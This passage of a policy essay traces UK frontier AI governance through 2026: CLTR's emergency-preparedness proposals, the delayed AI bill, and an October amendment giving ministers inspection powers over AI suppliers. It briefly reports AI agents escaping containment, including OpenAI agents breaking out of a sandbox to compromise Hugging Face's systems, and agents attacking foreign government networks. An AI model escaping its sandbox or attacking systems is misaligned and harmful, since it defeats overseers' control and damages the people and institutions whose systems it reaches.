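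The United States already has that jurisdiction. In 2026 its government blocked non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable model after the company released it. Ritchie points out that Britain had no say and no equivalent power. A Commons committee cited American restrictions as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

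If the gang had run an open-weight model on its own computers, most of the powers CLTR proposes would be useless, because there would be no account to close or company records to demand. Ministers could ask websites to remove the model, but the gang would keep its copy. If the gang had rented servers in Britain, ministers could try to have them shut down. The MP Alex Sobel proposed a "kill switch" for this in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). Otherwise, the most useful part of CLTR's plan would be preparation, such as having engineers practise running the pumps by hand.

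### Preparing for dangerous models or preventing them

Shaffer Shane told TIME that emergency preparedness meant "accepting that you're not going to have those types of interventions", referring to regulation of the models themselves. He said there would be "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want", and the question was how to prepare for that. TIME summed up the advice as not regulating models at all. This would also spare Britain a quarrel with the Trump administration, which disliked the EU's AI Act.

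That summary goes further than the framework of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which includes prevention among its four aims. In early 2024 CLTR asked for a law on the most capable AI systems, and in February 2026 it published a report on how the government could manage the risk of losing control of AI. Shaffer Shane's remarks make more sense as advice for a government that cannot prevent dangerous models from spreading, or will not try.

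There is good evidence that prevention will often fail. Rescorla (2026), in a paper on AI and security, concludes that stopping sophisticated users from misusing models is impractical. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND, warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. Britain has the added problem that most of the companies are based elsewhere. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead the effort to agree global guardrails against loss of control, but only if the United States and China take part.

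AI models can also be dangerous before they are widely deployed. According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026. In one case, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for running software safely, and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reporting duty that began when a model went on sale might not cover an escape like this. A duty that applied only to companies would not cover AISI's failure. That is a good reason to extend Shaffer Shane's 2024 idea of government reporting, which covered public services, to the government's own tests.

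Ritchie objects that an early warning system is only half of the solution. If AISI is a fire alarm, Britain also needs "the sprinklers and fire exits". CLTR's emergency plans would provide the exits. Ritchie argues that the sprinklers, meaning prevention by developers, are needed because only developers can fix some dangers, and because attack is easier than defence for many of the worst ones. Someone who makes a virus that kills too few people can try again, but a vaccine that does not work quickly leaves everyone exposed. Emergency powers and exercises might reduce deaths in such a pandemic, but preventing the model from helping to make the virus would be far better.

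This is a strong argument that some government should regulate models, but a weaker one that British regulation can solve the problem. Ritchie concedes that banning an American model in Britain would not stop a virus made with it from crossing the border. The reply is that acting alone would still give Britain more to bargain with in later negotiations, and that many harms are domestic. If a model can too easily be prompted into sexual conversations with children, Britain can keep it out even if the United States disagrees.

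British rules on models would therefore work best against harms that are serious but would never justify emergency powers. Harms from the AI companions and tutors in Shaffer Shane's 2024 paper are an example, and a law confined to security incidents would probably leave them out. Britain needs to prepare for an engineered pandemic or a major cyber attack whether or not it regulates models, because it cannot count on other countries to regulate theirs.

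Preparedness also avoids most of the drawbacks that critics see in regulating models. They argue that such regulation holds back innovation, science and competition while doing little to prevent harm, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* records. An exercise in Whitehall does not delay anyone's research, but somebody still has to pay for it. A water company that trains its staff to run the pumps by hand is paying to prepare for a danger that an AI developer helped to create. CLTR's reporting duty and joint exercises would shift only a little of that cost to the developer.

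## What became of the bill and the proposals

Peter Kyle said in July 2024 that a consultation on the frontier AI bill would follow "shortly", and the government repeated the word in its reply to a Commons committee's report on the governance of AI. According to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*, ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation, covering the small number of organisations that develop the most powerful systems. They also agreed to put the institute on a statutory footing, and had so far dropped nothing from the plan.

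### From "shortly" to "in due course"

In March 2025 an MP asked the science department whether it might give the institute regulatory powers, including over safety testing and enforcement. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied on 31 March that the government was still refining its proposals and would consult "in due course", without giving a date (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Clark said the government would support the institute and help it grow, but did not say whether it would get any powers.

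That July, an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark replied on 18 July that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by the existing expert regulators. The reply did not mention a bill, a consultation or statutory powers.

Clark's answer was strictly consistent with earlier policy, since a government can regulate most AI where people use it and still make a special law for a handful of developers, as Kyle had proposed a year earlier. But the MP had asked about the special law, and Clark described only the general approach. The only reason for delay given in either answer was that the proposals were unfinished. Newspapers reported two other reasons in 2025: ministers wanted to stay aligned with the Trump administration, and they had come to prefer a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

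Ministers were under no pressure from the parliamentary timetable, because the session that opened in July 2024 lasted until spring 2026 and there was no King's Speech in 2025 at which the bill's absence would have been conspicuous. The government introduced a different bill in 2025, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. MPs debated its principles on 6 January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). An unfinished bill normally lapses when a session ends, but the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 confirmed that this one would continue in the next, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). The frontier AI bill had no text to carry over. When ministers decided in autumn 2026 that they wanted some powers over AI companies quickly,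 they could amend the cyber bill, which was already in the House of Lords.

### A minister for AI, but no AI bill

By then Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the science department that was supposed to write the AI bill no longer existed. A Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was now responsible for science, and a Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport for digital policy. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, worked from the Cabinet Office and had a seat in cabinet.

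The institute survived the upheaval, but without a statutory footing it did so only because ministers wanted to keep it.

Pressure for legislation grew in September. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 7 September that peers had called for emergency powers, such as a "kill switch" that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. The other half of the problem, according to the article, was British firms' reliance on foreign technology. The two halves are connected, because a minister will be slow to switch off a model that hospitals and water companies depend on and cannot replace.

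Reports then emerged that AI agents made by American companies had attacked the computer systems of government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of failing to "act responsibly". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes how these events led to calls for a law on frontier AI and, from some people, for a law on superintelligence.

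At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model at all.

The legal part of this claim is wrong, or at least much too strong. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on other people's work without a licence risks being sued by the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. The civil risk also depends on where the training happens. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in the English courts, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any of the training took place in Britain.

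The argument is also largely irrelevant to the promised bill, which was mainly about models that companies train abroad and sell in the UK, because a shortage of British data centres does not restrict those models.

### The programme of 12 October

In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) set out what the government would do instead. He was less dismissive of new laws, saying that "We will legislate wherever necessary", but he put more weight on institutions with the expertise to act. As an example, he said that early laws to protect children in the mills during the Industrial Revolution achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

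The example is an odd one for a minister who was not promising an AI bill, because the 1833 Act gave those four inspectors a legal right to enter factories and the AI Security Institute has no such right.

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament that day, Narayan (2026) reported that ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The talks had run from a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations in New York. They succeeded, and the institute was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

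CLTR had called the companies' commitments fragile a year earlier. The lengths to which ministers went to keep the institute's access are probably the best evidence for that description, since secure access would not have needed such effort. American officials also took part in the talks, which suggests that the access may depend on the US government's goodwill as well as the companies', a difficulty that a British law would not remove.

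Most of the programme needed no legislation. Two pilot schemes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code across 18 departments. Narayan extended the work. The government would explore whether British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders verify what AI developers say about their systems. A taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance and reporting to the Prime Minister would lead the longer-term work.

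Narayan said officials were taking "the first steps" towards a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm, which is similar to CLTR's preparedness framework. Government would have to establish quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected. The National Cyber Security Centre, the digital and culture department and the institute were working on this together, which begins to address CLTR's question of who would be in charge.

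Narayan also said the government was considering how to strengthen the cyber bill against two AI risks, cyber attacks and loss of control. It was looking at how to identify and report near misses, and how to learn from AI incidents so that they did not recur.

### The October clause

The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them happening again. Regulations and a consultation with industry would come later. The same package limited the foreign governments that could receive information under the bill to those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

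The powers look much larger. Smith, a critic of the clause, writes that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their own models. Smith says ministers could impose sanctions on a company that refused. Neither Smith nor Narayan describes any new legal power for the institute, though officials would presumably need its staff to interpret what they obtained.

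The law would apply to a developer through its customers. Smith explains that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model and its developer could both count as critical suppliers. The same could happen if the energy company builds its own system on an open-weight model.

CLTR's proposed law would have covered developers of highly capable models, whoever used them. Under the clause, coverage depends on whether an essential service relies on the model. The clause could therefore cover a frontier model that helps run a power station, but not one that only tutors children. It might also cover a small developer whose free model ends up in an energy company's software, although a frontier AI bill would not have. In effect, ministers had extended Clark's principle of regulating AI at the point of use to developers further up the supply chain.

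One advantage of this is that a foreign company supplying British power stations has British business to lose. The advantage disappears with open-weight models, because their developers may have no British customers and may not know that anyone in Britain is using them.

The weakness is that incidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents begin inside a developer's laboratory. A company already covered as a supplier might have to let inspectors look at its laboratory work, depending on how the regulations are written, but a company with no customers in essential services would not have to.

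### Objections from both sides

Smith's main complaint is that the clause would get too little scrutiny. The government introduced it at the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes, and Smith expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. The dates support this fairly well. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that ministers would consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services. The government had tabled the amendment by 19 October, a week before the debate. MPs had already dealt with the bill before it went to the Lords, so no Commons committee had examined the clause line by line.

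The bill returned to the Commons on 24 November for MPs to consider the Lords' amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), though MPs usually deal with all the Lords' amendments in a single sitting at that stage. The Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. As of 5 December the bill was not law, and the government could not yet inspect or sanction anyone under it.

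The government points to the promised consultation, since much of the detail will be in regulations. This is only a partial answer, because companies will be able to comment on the detail but Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them. A power this broad over an industry this important deserved more than a fortnight, and ministers had been promising legislation on frontier AI for more than two years.

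Smith also fears that regulation will delay British access to new models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Britain has no developer of general-purpose models of its own, and cyber defenders need the best models as much as attackers do. In October someone used OpenAI's tools to find a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is used by 70% of websites.

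Either side can cite those numbers. Britain had no frontier AI law when companies delayed that 7%, so the clause cannot have caused those delays. If the clause raised Britain's figure to the EU's, companies would delay or withhold about four more releases in every hundred. The loss would be modest if those were minor models, but serious if they included the model that finds the next security flaw in PHP. Narayan replies, in effect, that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of what they make.

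Other critics thought the bill too weak. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reported on 16 November that the Lords' National Resilience Committee wanted wider cyber regulation and regulators with the resources to enforce it. The committee was mainly concerned with Russia, China and Iran, but its point about resources applies equally to AI. A regulator can make little use of a right to inspect a frontier company if none of its staff understand the model. The institute has staff who do, which is a reason to set out its role in law rather than leave it to arrangements between departments.

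### Principles at the end of November

Burnham had earlier said that he needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI. His tone changed at the end of November, after a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. He said the attackers had probably used AI tools. He also warned that AI could outpace human control and needed guardrails, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and he proposed a rapid review of cyber defences in every department.

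Burnham offered four principles but did not promise a law. Khan (2026) lists them in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and maximising benefits while reducing risks. Khan objected that "principles are not laws." Transparency and independent verification are close to what CLTR had wanted the law to require in early 2024. Burnham also wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to develop a global code on AI. A code might reach companies that British law cannot, but Britain would be asking other governments for rules it had not made itself.

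### CLTR's proposals in December 2026

Several of the government's measures resemble CLTR's proposals. Within about a year of the preparedness framework, ministers were planning for AI emergencies, looking at near misses and seeking powers to inspect developers. Narayan's statement also referred to "loss of control" risks, the subject of a CLTR report that February. But the statement's list of the government's partners in this work includes no think tanks. The events of 2026 are also enough to explain the measures, because reports of AI agents attacking its allies' computers would have led the government to consider emergency plans without CLTR's work.

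The table sets CLTR's main proposals against the position on 5 December 2026. Parliament had enacted none of them.

| CLTR's proposal | Status | What existed instead |
|---|---|---|
| A law covering the developers of highly capable general-purpose models | Absent | The October clause would cover developers whose models essential services depend on, whatever the models' capability |
| A legal right for the institute to access models | Absent | Access by agreement with the companies, which ministers had to negotiate to keep |
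| A duty on AI companies to report serious incidents | Proposed in part | The cyber bill would make digital service providers, data centres and others report within 24 hours, with a fuller report within 72; ministers were considering AI near misses |
| Powers to demand information from AI companies | Proposed | Inspection and testing under the October clause, with sanctions for refusal |
| A power to restrict access to a model in an emergency | Absent | Peers had called for a "kill switch", and ministers had said they were exploring such powers |
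| A national AI Security Strategy | Partly met | Early plans for incidents involving AI agents, and a National Cyber Action Plan in preparation |
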